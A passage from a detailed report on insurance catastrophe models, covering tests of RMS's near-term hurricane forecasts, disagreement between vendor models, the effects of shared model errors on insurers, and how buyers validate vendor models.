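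The vendors made a similar defence. RMS told PropertyCasualty360 that its model estimated an average over many five-year periods and was not meant to predict the number of landfalls in any one of them. David Smith of EQECAT pointed out that losses averaged about $3 billion a year from 2006 to 2010, but about $15 billion if the average started in 2004. His figures show how unstable short averages are, but starting in 2004 would mean testing the forecasts partly on the two seasons that had prompted them.

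### What the number of landfalls shows

The number of landfalls is a better test, because an expensive storm counts the same as any other. Four hurricanes hit the United States from 2006 to 2010, and none was major. The table gives the chance of so few landfalls if they follow a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent events.

| Landfalls, 2006–2010 | Actual | Expected by RMS | Chance of so few | Expected at long-run rate | Chance of so few |
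|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hurricanes | 4 | 10.5 | 2.1% | 8.5 | 7.4% |
| Major hurricanes | 0 | 4.5 | 1.1% | 3.3 | 3.7% |

St. John gave RMS's forecast as at least 11 landfalls, which would reduce the 2.1% to 1.5%. The period was unusually quiet even by the long-run average. The record for major and weaker hurricanes together is about four times as likely at the long-run rate as at RMS's rate. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely to be right should have been about 80% confident in the long-run rate by the end of 2010.

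This probably overstates the evidence, because hurricanes in the same season are not fully independent. For example, 2010 was one of the busiest Atlantic seasons on record, yet no hurricane reached the American coast. RMS attributed such differences largely to steering winds, according to Canadian Underwriter's *RMS fires back at report criticizing near-term hurricane models* (2011). The same winds can turn away several storms in one year.

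The five new seasons are a fairer test of RMS's rate than the 11 seasons to 2005. Those earlier seasons had about 26 landfalls, which favours RMS's rate by about 3 to 1, but RMS and its experts had already used them to make the forecast, and had started the count in 1995 because the busy phase began then.

Clark thought it might take a couple of decades to detect a trend in landfalls, but even that seems optimistic. Rates of 1.7 and 2.1 a year are so close that it would typically take about 70 years of data to favour the correct one by 20 to 1, and RMS issues a new forecast long before then.

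### Five-year rates today

Gray (2021) recounts in *Hazardous simulations* that after 2005, no major hurricane hit the United States until 2017. The chance of 11 seasons in a row without one is about 0.07% at the long-run rate and about 0.005% at the rate RMS forecast in 2005. As with Tampa's long gap, these figures overstate the evidence, but the 11-season gap is still some evidence against RMS's original rate.

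Hurricane activity then increased. The 2020 season had 30 named storms, the most on record, and RMS raised its landfall forecast for 2021–2025 (Waters, 2021, *North Atlantic Hurricane Version 21*). Insurers had several years of multibillion-dollar losses before 2025, when no hurricane made landfall in the United States. WTW's *Are moderate hurricanes getting squeezed out of the North Atlantic* (2026) attributes that quiet year to winds that steered storms away from the coast. The costly years don't show that the 2005 forecast was right, because it covered only 2006 to 2010.

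RMS, now part of Moody's, still offers both long-run and five-year rates. Its Version 25, released in May 2025, updated both, according to Reinsurance News. AIR replaced its five-year forecast with a supplement to its standard model, a set of storms based on past years when the Atlantic was warm. In *The Near-Term Fallacy*, AIR called projections based on sea temperature forecasts "scientifically unsound".

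RMS no longer relies on expert panels to set its five-year rates. It combines 13 statistical models and gives more weight to those that would have best predicted past landfalls. In InsuranceERM's *RMS responds to AIR's attack on hurricane risk modelling* (2018), RMS claimed that this method would have predicted landfalls better than the long-run average over the previous 50 years. This is better evidence than an expert panel's opinion, but those 50 years included only about two changes between active and quiet phases, and the modellers already knew when they had happened.

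## How far competing vendor models disagree

RMS, AIR and EQECAT arrived at very similar increases for their five-year hurricane models after 2005. Vendors agree much less about the risk to a particular town. Heitfield, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, compared the seven hurricane models that Florida had approved in 2021 and found large differences between their estimates for the same ZIP codes. He also found that homeowners pay more for insurance where the models disagree more.

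### Seven estimates for each ZIP code

Florida makes vendors report their estimates of average annual loss per dollar of insured value in every ZIP code, before deductibles. Heitfield collected these estimates for 2019 and 2021. He measured disagreement in each ZIP code by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the seven estimates divided by their mean. In 2021 it averaged 0.31 across ZIP codes and ranged from 0.15 to 0.62.

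In 2021, the models' estimates of annual loss averaged $4.25 per $1,000 of insured value, or $1,275 for a house insured for $300,000. With a coefficient of variation of 0.31, the standard deviation of the seven estimates for that house would be about $400.

The models mostly agree about which parts of Florida are riskier, but not about how much riskier. Losses fall steeply from south to north in a couple of models and more gently in others. The gap between coastal and inland losses is also much larger in some models than in others. In the riskiest quarter of ZIP codes, the lowest of the seven estimates is similar to the average estimate for the next-riskiest quarter.

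Heitfield argues that these differences come from the vendors' methods rather than from sampling error, the chance variation between different samples of data. Hurricane vendors all start from the same storm record, so their estimates must differ because of how they adjust that record, calculate local winds, convert wind into damage and allow for rising repair costs.

This is a good explanation of why the models differ, but sampling error could still be large. If Florida happened to have unusually few severe hurricanes in the past century, all seven models would tend to underestimate losses, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

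### What disagreement costs homeowners

To see whether disagreement affects prices, Heitfield used average home-insurance premiums that the US Treasury's Federal Insurance Office released in 2025. The data cover 560 Florida ZIP codes with 76% of the state's population, but omit many rural areas. He estimated how premiums vary with the coefficient of variation, controlling for expected hurricane losses, house prices, income and population density.

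ZIP codes where the models disagree may also have other hazards that raise premiums, so comparing ZIP codes with each other could mislead. Heitfield therefore also looked at changes within each ZIP code between 2019 and 2021, because features that stayed the same can't explain a change in premiums. Major updates by some vendors during that period had increased disagreement in some places and reduced it in others.

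The changes within ZIP codes imply that 10% less dispersion would lower premiums by about 1.5%. An estimate that also uses the differences between ZIP codes gives 2.7%. In the median ZIP code, where the predicted premium was about $3,270 in 2021, these percentages come to $49 and $89 a year, which is the source of Heitfield's estimate that a typical homeowner would have saved $50 to $90. (A 10% reduction would take the average coefficient only from 0.31 to 0.28.)

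The lower figure is more credible because it controls for fixed differences between places. It still rests on two years of data, and Heitfield had no direct measure of tail risk by ZIP code. If an update raised both a place's estimated tail losses and the disagreement between models, insurers might have charged more because of the tail losses rather than the disagreement.

Less disagreement wouldn't necessarily mean better models, either. If six vendors copied the seventh, the disagreement would disappear and premiums might fall without anyone having learned more about hurricanes.

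### Caution or cherry-picking

Heitfield offers two explanations for the higher premiums. One is ambiguity aversion, the tendency to prefer known odds to unknown ones. Suppose an insurer expects to pay $1,000 a year in hurricane claims on a house, but the approved models' estimates range from $700 to $1,500. An insurer that dislikes ambiguity sets its price as if the $1,500 estimate were right.

The other explanation is what he calls cherry-picking. Florida limits premiums based partly on the losses that insurers report from approved models. An insurer that firmly believes the $1,000 estimate can still submit the $1,500 one to justify a higher premium. If a vendor then released a model that gave $1,800, both insurers would want to use it.

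Heitfield's data cannot separate the two explanations. In his theoretical model, both kinds of insurer submit the highest estimate wherever the state's limit holds premiums down, and he assumes that the limit does this throughout Florida. He suggests comparing states that regulate prices strictly with states that don't. A change in Florida law may also help. Insurance Journal reports that since 2023 insurers have been able to average two or more approved models, whereas before they had to choose one. All of Heitfield's premiums predate the change.

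A state could stop insurers from cherry-picking models by requiring them to use a blend. But an insurer that really fears the highest estimate is right might respond to the resulting lower price limit by covering fewer houses.

### Disagreement about the largest losses

Heitfield's figures are for average losses. Tail estimates from several vendors for the same properties are harder to find, but the Texas Windstorm Insurance Association (TWIA), which insures coastal property against wind and hail, publishes some. *Estimated Aggregate Annual Losses* (2024) gives four models' results for TWIA's 256,479 insured structures. The table shows total losses for the year from hurricanes and thunderstorms, using long-run hurricane rates and leaving out storm surge.

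| Loss ($ million) | RMS | Verisk | Impact Forecasting | CoreLogic | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average annual | 314 | 360 | 259 | 265 | 1.39 |
| 1-in-20-year | 1,481 | 1,656 | 1,246 | 1,258 | 1.33 |
| 1-in-100-year | 5,331 | 6,690 | 4,581 | 5,023 | 1.46 |
| 1-in-250-year | 8,940 | 10,366 | 7,720 | 7,998 | 1.34 |
| 1-in-1,000-year | 16,843 | 17,442 | 13,285 | 13,046 | 1.34 |

The coefficient of variation for the average annual loss is about 0.16, half of Heitfield's figure for a typical Florida ZIP code. The comparison is loose because the states and models differ, but it fits Milliman's observation that model estimates differ less for whole portfolios than for individual properties.

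The highest of the four estimates of TWIA's 1-in-100-year loss is 1.46 times the lowest, so at least one must be wrong by a factor of 1.2 or more, whatever the true loss is. The spread sets no upper limit on the error, because all four estimates could be far too low.

The models agree about as well on the 1-in-1,000-year loss as on the 1-in-20-year loss. But a century of records should contain about five years with losses above the 1-in-20-year level and probably none above the 1-in-1,000-year level, so estimates of the rarer loss should be far more uncertain. Disagreement between the models therefore does not measure how uncertain their estimates are.

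The vendors' ranking can also change quickly. A year earlier, Impact Forecasting's 1-in-100-year loss for TWIA was the second highest of the four. TWIA's insured value then rose by 26%, and all four vendors released new versions of their models. Impact Forecasting's estimate rose by only 10%, while RMS's rose by 36% and CoreLogic's by 39%, which left Impact Forecasting's the lowest. An insurer that relied only on RMS would have concluded that its risk had grown much more than if it had relied only on Impact Forecasting.

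Published ranges for Florida are much wider. *The Prediction Racket* (Weinkle, 2013), a doctoral thesis on the state's hurricane insurance, gives a range of $18 billion to $146 billion for the 1-in-100-year loss on a single portfolio. *The Truthiness about Hurricane Catastrophe Models* (Weinkle and Pielke, 2017) gives a range of $33 billion to $192 billion across five models, according to *Validation and Comparison of U.S. Loss Estimates from Catastrophe Flood Models* (Dusseau, Zobel and Schwalm, 2026).

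These ranges include the 95% uncertainty bands that vendors put around their estimates, so the estimates themselves were closer together than, for example, $33 billion and $192 billion. The vendors also disagree about the width of those bands. Guy Carpenter judged three vendors' bands too narrow and found that the vendors had used very different assumptions or methods to calculate them.

Weinkle and Pielke conclude that there is no scientific way to determine a single "true" hurricane risk, and that modellers' choices reflect the outcomes they prefer. The ranges support the first claim but not the second, because modellers with no preferred outcome could disagree this much when the data allow several reasonable choices.

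Earthquake models can differ even more than the Texas hurricane models. Styles (2016), in *Hazard validation of vendor catastrophe models with application to reinsurance*, describes three vendors' models of the property insured by one Chilean company. Their estimates of the 1-in-250-year loss, before any policy terms, differed by up to 60%, or $2.5 billion. The estimates ranged from about $4.2 billion to $6.7 billion if Styles measured the 60% from the lowest, or from about $1.7 billion to $4.2 billion if she measured it from the highest.

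Styles worked for the reinsurer Aspen Re, which had to decide whether to use one of the models or a blend of them to price its cover. Even finding out why the models differed was hard. One model's figures for ground shaking already included the effect of soft soil, another's were for solid rock, and Styles did not know which kind the third produced. Aspen Re allowed three months for the work.

Some apparent disagreements arise because the estimates cover different losses. About a week after Hurricane Milton struck Florida in October 2024, modelling firms' estimates of the insured loss ranged from $17 billion to $50 billion, but only CoreLogic and Moody's RMS had included claims on the federal flood programme, according to Carrier Management.

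### Flood models

Flood models have had less public scrutiny than hurricane models. Dusseau and colleagues compared average losses from seven flood models. The three that the federal flood programme uses gave an average loss of $1.80 a year per $1,000 of cover, within 4% of the $1.74 implied by the programme's claims since 1978, adjusted for growth. In Florida, Verisk's model gave $2.26, about 13 times KCC's $0.17. First Street, which supplies flood ratings to property websites, gave national estimates roughly twice as high as other models'.

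None of these figures is safe to use yet. Dusseau and colleagues have told the journal that the paper contains errors in its data and methods, and the journal is reviewing it for a major correction. The notice does not identify which results are wrong.

Even if the 4% match holds up, it will be weak evidence about rare floods. The comparison includes modelled losses only up to the 1-in-150-year level, because the claims record contains nothing much rarer. Including larger losses raises the models' average to $2.63, about 50% above the historical figure. The historical figure is also unstable, since using only claims from 2000 onwards would raise it to $2.37.

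Dusseau and colleagues point out that KCC's model assumes less damage at a given depth of water. In 15 feet of inland floodwater, it puts damage at about 57% of a building's value, compared with 72–74% in two other models. That difference is far too small to explain the thirteenfold gap on its own. The researchers also mention KCC's simpler method of simulating storm surge, but do not work out how much it contributes.

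One study found that two flood models of Los Angeles agreed on which properties were at risk only about a quarter of the time. Another compared eight global flood models for China and found that their estimates of the flooded area differed by up to a factor of four.

### What agreement proves

A buyer with several models might hope that their errors cancel out when it averages them. How far they do depends on whether the models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of *n* models has an error with variance *s*², and the errors of any two models have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. The sum of the errors has a variance of *ns*² from the individual models plus *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*² from the pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives

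variance of the average = *s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

Averaging three models with uncorrelated errors cuts the variance to a third of *s*², so the standard error, its square root, falls by 42%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, the variance is 0.8*s*² and the standard error falls by about 11%. Adding more models hardly helps, because the variance can't fall below *rs*², which here is 0.7*s*².

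| Number of models averaged | Cut in standard error, *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 13% | 8% | 3% |
| 3 | 42% | 18% | 11% | 3% |
| 7 | 62% | 24% | 14% | 4% |
| No limit | 100% | 29% | 16% | 5% |

Shared errors also make models look more accurate than they are. They move all the models' estimates in the same direction, so the standard deviation between models is typically only *s*√(1 − *r*), where *s* is each model's standard error and *r* is the correlation between their errors. Heitfield's average coefficient of variation of 0.31 could therefore reflect different levels of accuracy, and a buyer couldn't tell which from the seven estimates alone. If the errors are unrelated, each model has a standard error of about 31% and the average of all seven has one of about 12%. If the correlation is 0.7, those standard errors are about 57% and 49%.

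Nobody can calculate *r* from the models alone, because that would require knowing the true losses. But there is good reason to think it is high. Developers share some methods and data, which is why Guy Carpenter warns against treating the differences between models as a measure of uncertainty.

In 1999, John Major gave a range of 50% to 230% of a model's figure for the total uncertainty. On a logarithmic scale, this implies a standard error nearly five times the standard deviation of the four Texas estimates of the 1-in-100-year loss. If both figures are about right, *r* is around 0.95. If Major's range is twice as wide as it should be, *r* is still about 0.8. This rough calculation uses only four models, and Major's range was for a national insurer, so it only suggests that 0.7 is not an extreme assumption.

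Averaging is still useful to a buyer that can't tell which model is best, because it avoids the risk of relying entirely on the worst one. But the formula assumes the models are equally good. If one has a standard error of 10% and another has an unrelated error of 30%, their simple average has a standard error of about 16%, which is worse than the better model alone.

The choice of weights can matter as much as the decision to average. For the 2025 hurricane season, TWIA gave half the weight to Impact Forecasting, a quarter each to RMS and CoreLogic, and none to Verisk. For 2026, a TWIA committee recommended 20% each for the models with the highest and lowest estimates and 30% each for the other two. Applied to the same 1-in-100-year losses from the table above, the 2025 weights give $4.88 billion and the weights recommended for 2026 give $5.36 billion, about 10% more.

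Agreement between models is strong evidence only if they could easily have disagreed. Weinkle argues that a conclusion shared by hurricane models means little unless they reached it from independent assumptions. Before 2011, the widely available models of Japan all ruled out a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Tohoku. RMS had built its model from government hazard maps. A second model built from the same maps would have added almost no evidence, but one that used the geological traces of older earthquakes might have revealed the mistake.

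## How buyers choose models and share their errors

An insurer can add error to its estimates by choosing among models, even if every model is right on average. Suppose three vendors estimate a 1-in-200-year loss, each with a standard error of 30%, and their errors are unrelated and follow a normal distribution. The lowest of the three estimates will be about 25% below the true loss on average, so an insurer that always picks the lowest will hold too little capital. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, the lowest estimate will be about 14% below the true loss on average, because the models differ less.

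Aggarwal, Beck and colleagues (2015) point out in *Model risk*, a paper for British actuaries, that a model creates no model risk unless someone uses it. The fullest account of how using models creates risk is *Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance*, a 2015 white paper by the Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party, from the University of Oxford and the insurer Amlin. Employees of RMS, AIR and CoreLogic helped write it, along with insurers, brokers and an actuary from the Bank of England. They had reasons to avoid criticising their own industry, so their criticisms deserve some weight.

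The working party traced shared errors to models and their data, to organisations, and to individual behaviour. Many insurers can make the same error if a vendor's software fills gaps in their data in the same way. For example, if the software treats every building of unknown construction as average for its area, its estimates may be wrong for a whole class of buildings for every client.

### The appeal of a convenient number

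Rick Thomas of the reinsurance broker Acrisure Re writes in Insurance Day's *Are catastrophe models broken?* that most people in the insurance market gain from low estimates in most years. Insurance buyers want low premiums. Brokers often earn a percentage of the premium, but they win clients by finding cheaper cover. Reinsurers want business, and their investors like portfolios that look profitable. Of the six groups Thomas lists, only regulators have little to gain, and even they can anger voters if their caution makes insurance expensive.

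This is one broker's opinion, and a high estimate sometimes suits insurers better than a low one. As Heitfield argued, Florida insurers may prefer a high estimate because it helps them justify higher premiums to the state.

Buyers are also less likely to check a convenient number carefully, a pattern the working party calls biased error search. In 2012, JPMorgan's investment office wanted to reduce its value at risk, an estimate of how much it could lose in a bad period. The bank introduced a new model that was expected to produce a lower figure. A spreadsheet error in the model halved the volatility, which lowered the figure further, and the bank went on to lose about $6 billion. An insurer that receives a new model showing twice the expected loss will probably spend weeks looking for a mistake, but it may look less hard if the model shows half the expected loss. Nobody has measured how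 large a bias this creates.

### Slow feedback and personal risk

An underwriter of rare losses can be badly wrong for a whole career without finding out, whereas a car insurer that charges too little learns this from its claims within a year or two. Sandberg (2015), one of the white paper's Oxford contributors, likewise argues in *All models are wrong, some are useful* that successful careers in predicting risk may owe more to luck than to skill.

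The insurer with the lowest estimate of the risk can offer the lowest price and win the business. More cautious competitors must then cut their prices or lose customers. This can happen even if nobody picks a model for its convenience, because customers choose the insurers that happen to underestimate the risk.

Thomas thinks the market becomes too optimistic after a few quiet years and too pessimistic after a run of disasters. Both reactions are probably too strong if insurers are revising their tail estimates, since a few years of losses provide very little evidence about a 1-in-200-year event. They are more reasonable if new claims have exposed a mistake in the damage estimates.

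Employees also take a personal risk if they depart from the common model. The working party quotes the saying that nobody ever got fired for buying IBM. If a manager follows the usual model and a disaster costs three times the estimate, competitors will have made the same mistake and everyone can blame the vendor. A manager who rejects the model and turns down profitable business must explain that decision every year until the disaster comes. An employee who notices a flaw may also keep quiet, assuming that one of the many other users would already have reported a real problem.

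### Settling on one vendor

A good catastrophe model is expensive to build, so it is much cheaper for a few vendors to supply the whole industry than for insurers to build their own. Each extra model an insurer uses requires a licence fee and staff time. Getting a regulator to accept an unusual model also takes more work, and the working party worried that Solvency II, the European Union's insurance rules, would discourage alternatives.

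The best public data on these choices come from Bermuda, a centre of catastrophe reinsurance, where the Bermuda Monetary Authority (BMA) surveys large commercial insurers and reinsurers every year. The table combines figures from the BMA's *Catastrophe Risk in Bermuda* (2016) and *Catastrophe Risk Modelling 2024 Report* (2025), and from Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer's *A simulation of the insurance industry* (2019).

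| Share of respondents | 2011 | 2017 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use one vendor's model | 39% | 59% | 71% | 83% | 70% | 87% |
| Use two | 39% | 41% | 29% | 17% | 30% | 13% |
| Use three | 21% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Use RMS, alone or with others | 94% | 81% | 63% | 53% | 58% | 50% |
| Use AIR, alone or with others | 64% | 59% | 66% | 63% | 73% | 63% |

Firms are clearly moving towards a single vendor, although the figures vary from year to year. The 2024 percentages suggest a sample of only about 30 firms, so about six of them could account for the drop since 2023 in the use of two models. The question also covers only AIR, RMS and EQECAT, so it misses any use of newer vendors. About 41% of respondents in 2024 had also built their own model.

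Licence fees can't be the only reason buyers rely on a single model to add up their risks. In 2024, 35% of respondents had licences for both AIR and RMS, but only 13% used both for this purpose. The work of running and reconciling two models probably deters some of the others who hold both licences.

The bottom rows of the table show that a serious flaw in RMS's model would have affected 94% of respondents in 2011 but only 50% in 2024. This complicates a common reading of the table as evidence of growing model homogeneity, in which many firms rely on the same few models and so make the same errors. Firms that use RMS alone have no second model to check it against, but more of their competitors would avoid the error than in 2011.

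An insurer's interest can differ from the industry's. Averaging two models gives an insurer a somewhat better estimate, but if every insurer averages the same two, they all share whatever error remains. If half used one model and half used the other, each insurer would be more exposed to its vendor's mistakes, but a mistake by one vendor would be less likely to ruin them all.

Insurers with different vendors can still make the same assumption. In 2024, 74% of the Bermuda respondents used a near-term view of hurricane frequency instead of the long-term average. If the near-term view is wrong, the insurers that use it get little protection from having different vendors.

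Insurers add a margin to their modelled losses, partly to allow for model error. It averaged 11.9% in 2024, which is small compared with John Major's estimate that the true loss could easily be half the modelled loss, or more than double it. Their capital protects them more. The Bermuda Monetary Authority reports that the average loss in the worst 1% of years, after reinsurance, would use up 29.5% of the typical respondent's capital. If all the models gave half the true loss and reinsurers still paid the same share, this loss would use up 59%. The typical firm would survive, but a firm with less capital might not.

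### A scorecard for shared model risk

The working party designed a scorecard for insurers to judge how much their own practices add to the industry's shared risk. The insurer marks itself from 0 (best) to 5 (worst) on ten factors, multiplies each mark by a weight, adds up the results and divides by 5, so the worst possible score is 100. Diversity of models, diversity of insured risks and competition in the insurer's markets have the largest weights, at 14 each. The other factors include data quality, the number of available suppliers, and how often the insurer chooses a model for reasons other than its scientific merit.

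The scorecard measures model diversity by how evenly the insurer relies on its models. If *x*₁ is the share of reliance on the first of *n* models, *x*₂ the share on the second, and so on, then

diversity = −(*x*₁ ln *x*₁ + *x*₂ ln *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ ln *x*ₙ) / ln *n*

The result is 1 if the insurer relies equally on every model and 0 if it relies entirely on one. An insurer that gives one model five times as much influence as each of two others gets 0.72, which earns a mark of 3.

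In the white paper's worked example, an imaginary insurer's total score improves from 61.6 to 57.8 in a year. New vendors entering its market lower the score by 4.4 points, but the insurer also concentrates its business in fewer kinds of risk, which raises it by 2.8.

The diversity formula has a serious weakness: it doesn't account for whether the models make the same mistakes. Three models built from the same storm record and damage curves would score a perfect 1 if the insurer used them equally. The weights are also uncertain, because there have been too few model failures to estimate them from data. The working party relied instead on expert opinion, a simulation and a small experiment with underwriters. It intended the scorecard to start discussions inside a company, and advised against using it to regulate or compare insurers, because they would learn to game it.

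### A simulated insurance industry

Heinrich and colleagues simulated an insurance industry, since nobody can rerun the real one with more model vendors. In the simulation, customers try to insure their 20,000 identical properties across four regions. Insurers collect premiums, pay claims and dividends, and buy cover from reinsurers or issue catastrophe bonds. Each simulation starts with 20 insurers and four reinsurers. New firms enter at random, and firms leave when they go bankrupt or can't find enough business.

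Catastrophes strike the regions at random and destroy between 25% and 100% of the insured value there. Before accepting a new customer, an insurer checks that its capital is at least twice its modelled 1-in-200-year loss in its riskiest region. Premiums fall as the industry's total capital grows.

Each of the four risk models underestimates the risk in a different region, which is the dangerous error, and overestimates it in the other three, so all four are equally accurate overall. Each firm uses only one model. In the first version of the industry, every firm uses the same model. In the second, the firms are divided between two models, and so on up to four.

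Heinrich and colleagues ran each version 400 times for 4,000 simulated months, or about 333 years, and discarded the first 100 years of each run so that the starting conditions would not affect the results. The same catastrophes occurred at the same times in all four versions. The table gives the number of episodes in which more than 10% of firms went bankrupt, first under the standard capital rule and then under a rule that required half as much capital.

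| Risk models in the industry | Standard capital, with reinsurance | Standard capital, no reinsurance | Half the capital, with reinsurance | Half the capital, no reinsurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,212 | 4,385 | 22,486 | 21,928 |
| 2 | 3,013 | 2,453 | 16,137 | 12,699 |
| 3 | 1,981 | 1,686 | 12,419 | 7,952 |
| 4 | 1,561 | 1,229 | 10,323 | 5,441 |

With reinsurance and the standard capital rule, using four models instead of one cut these mass bankruptcies by 63%. The total number of bankruptcy episodes hardly changed, but fewer of them became large. When all firms use the same model, they take on too much business in the same region, and a catastrophe there can bankrupt many of them at once. In the worst episodes with one model, more than a third of the firms failed.

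The industry with four models also had more insurers, about 68 on average instead of 52, and fewer uninsured properties. Premiums differed by only 1% to 2.5%.

In the simulation, reinsurance slightly reduced the number of mass bankruptcies when there was a single model, but increased it by 17% to 27% under the standard capital rule when there were two or more. The increase happened because a reinsurer that fails can't pay the insurers that depend on it. But reinsurance also let insurers cover more properties in almost every version of the simulation, so the results don't show that an industry would be better off without it.

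Raising the capital requirement reduced mass bankruptcies more than adding models did. In the industry with one model and reinsurance, doubling the required capital cut mass bankruptcies by 81%. Going from one model to four without raising the capital requirement cut them by 54%.

The simulation shows that shared errors can turn scattered bankruptcies into mass ones, even if no model is worse than another. It can't show how large this effect is in reality, because Heinrich and colleagues chose the errors themselves. No two of their models underestimate the same region, which gives the errors of any two models a correlation of −1/3. The errors of real hurricane models are probably strongly positively correlated, so adding another vendor is likely to help much less than in the simulation. Heinrich and colleagues, whose work Amlin funded, call their simulated industry "an entirely hypothetical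 world" and say that matching it to real markets would require much better data.

### Mortgage ratings before 2008

Credit ratings of mortgage securities are an example of an industry relying on the same faulty models. Before the financial crisis, American banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold claims on the payments in layers. Investors in the top layer got paid first and lost money only if a large share of the loans failed. Banks also bundled lower layers from many pools into securities called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which they divided into layers too.

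Most investors relied on a few rating agencies to judge how safe each layer was. The bank issuing a security paid for the rating and could go to another agency if one was too strict. A catastrophe modeller's client suffers if the model underestimates its losses, but a bank that sold its securities passed most of the losses to investors.

The top layer's safety depended heavily on default correlation, the tendency of loans to fail together. Suppose a pool has 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and the top layer loses money if more than 20 of them default. If defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about 1 in 50 million. Now suppose there is a 10% chance of a housing slump, and each loan has a 32% chance of default in a slump and a 2% chance otherwise. Each loan still has a 5% chance of default overall, and the correlation between any two defaults is only 0.17. But the top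 layer now has about a 1 in 10 chance of losing money.

The rating agencies relied largely on data from years when house prices were rising across most of the country, and they assumed correlations that were much too low. Many firms calculated joint defaults with a formula called the Gaussian copula, and Aggarwal and colleagues list over-reliance on it among their examples of costly model errors. Standard & Poor's had estimated that a CDO with its top rating, AAA, had a 0.12% chance of defaulting within five years. About 28% of them defaulted, more than 200 times the predicted rate. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's, which now owns RMS, later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

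We can't tell from these figures how much of the error came from the agencies' wish to please the banks. An honest agency with the same short record of house prices could also have set the correlation too low, and the example above shows that this mistake alone can be enough to cause such an error. But because the issuers paid them, the agencies had little reason to look for it.

The Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party blames the scale of the losses partly on the whole mortgage-securities industry using more or less the same models. The models also helped create the danger they failed to predict, because high ratings brought more money into mortgages, which fed the housing bubble. By contrast, underestimating hurricanes does not make them more frequent, though the resulting cheap insurance may encourage people to build on the coast.

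### The case for a shared model

Shared models have the advantage that many people test them. A vendor can check its damage estimates against claims from all its clients, and when one client finds an error, the vendor fixes it for the rest. If a hundred insurers each built their own model, each would have less data and a smaller budget than the vendor.

A shared model also makes prices easier to compare. A reinsurer can more easily tell which of two insurers' portfolios is riskier if both insurers modelled their losses with the same software. The working party accepts that models have lowered the cost of capital and made insurance more affordable. Although Thomas complains about optimism, he also credits models with bringing discipline to the market.

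These are good reasons to share a model's damage functions and data formats. They are much weaker reasons to share its estimates of how often severe events happen, because more clients provide more claims data but no more data on how often hurricanes occur. Correcting a shared model can also disrupt many insurers at once, as when RMS raised its estimated hurricane rates in 2006 and many insurers needed more capital at the same time.

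Using more models would not necessarily solve the problem. The working party cites an experiment in which programmers who worked independently on the same task still made similar errors in the same places. Insurers can get a more independent check by adding up everything they cover in one area, without using the modelled probabilities. An insurer that finds it covers $2 billion in a single town can limit its business there, even if the modelled chance of a disaster is almost zero.

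## How vendor models are validated and regulated

An insurer can limit how much it covers in one town without a vendor model, but it needs one to set prices and decide how much capital to hold. Insurers and banks do much of the work of judging whether a model is good enough for those uses, and a few governments also review models before companies may use them.

### One buyer's validation

*External Catastrophe Model Validation* (Lloyd's, 2012) shows how an imaginary insurer might validate a real vendor model, version 11 of RMS's American hurricane model. Lloyd's made up the insurer's test results and was not judging the model. Lloyd's expects more checking for perils that could cause an insurer larger losses, and hurricanes are one of this insurer's largest risks.

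The insurer begins with RMS's white papers, presentations and answers to questions, and records RMS's claims separately from its own opinion of them. These documents also show which parts of the model need the most attention. RMS's change to its five-year hurricane rates accounted for about 59% of the change in the industry's 1-in-100-year loss since the previous version. The Florida commission had accepted the wind model, but its review did not cover storm surge or the five-year rates, so an insurer that relied on Florida's approval would have had no outside check on the new rates.

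RMS presented its five-year method to a group of hurricane scientists in Bermuda in February 2012. They considered it thorough but noted that giving different weights to many forecasting models might add uncertainty without adding much skill.

The insurer in the example then checks one of RMS's assumptions against public data. Some of the forecasting models behind the five-year rates predict how many hurricanes will form in the Atlantic, then assume that a constant share will reach the United States. The insurer finds that warmer seas bring more tropical storms without a matching rise in hurricane landfalls, and concludes that the data don't strongly support the assumption.

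It also compares the model's average annual loss with what the storms of the past 111 years would cost today. In the example, the historical average is 73% of the model's. Leaving out simulated events rarer than 1 in 111 years raises this to 83%, so those events explain less than half of the gap. RMS again explains the gap by saying that a few extreme storms dominate the long-run average.

This explanation is reasonable, but it would also fit a model that overestimated losses. If the standard deviation of annual losses is twice their average, an average over 111 years has a standard error of about 19%. Either a correct model or one that was 20% too high could then easily exceed the historical average by this much. Simulated averages from three other vendors were also 22% to 28% above their historical ones, but that adds little reassurance because all the vendors used much the same century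 of storms.

### Matching the model to the portfolio

Next, the insurer runs the model on its own policies and changes one setting at a time. Removing details such as each building's age and construction raises the modeled losses and has the largest effect of any change. Switching from five-year to long-run hurricane rates has the second largest. One of the insurer's portfolios is slightly more sensitive to storm surge and hurricane rates than the whole industry was in similar tests that RMS had published. The insurer expected this because that portfolio has more property near the coast. These tests show which assumptions matter most to this insurer, but not which setting is correct.

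The insurer also covers an unusually large number of schools. After Hurricane Ike, RMS raised its damage estimates for schools, citing features such as gyms and large windows. The new version increases schools' share of the insurer's 1-in-200-year loss from 18% to 23%. RMS recommended classing every building at a school as a school building. The insurer instead classes sports halls as entertainment venues and administration buildings as offices, which lowers the share to 19%, closer to its own claims history.

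If nothing else changes, this reclassification cuts the insurer's total 1-in-200-year loss by about 5%. It could be an improvement, because the insurer knows its buildings better than RMS does. But if RMS calculated its school damage curve from claims on whole sites, as its advice suggests, the curve is already an average that includes gyms and offices. Reclassifying some of those buildings while using the same curve for the rest could make the estimate too low. The insurer would need to ask RMS how it classified the claims.

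Testing the model against the insurer's past losses is difficult because its portfolio has changed since 2005. Six of the ten clients that cost it the most in Hurricane Rita that year are no longer in the portfolio. The insurer has also shifted its business away from the coast and raised deductibles. The seven contracts that caused about half of its losses from Hurricane Katrina would now cause less than a quarter. An insurer that had kept its 2005 policy records could test the damage estimates more fairly by running those records through the new model.

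The table summarises what a buyer without the code can and can't check.

| Part of the model | What the buyer can test | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
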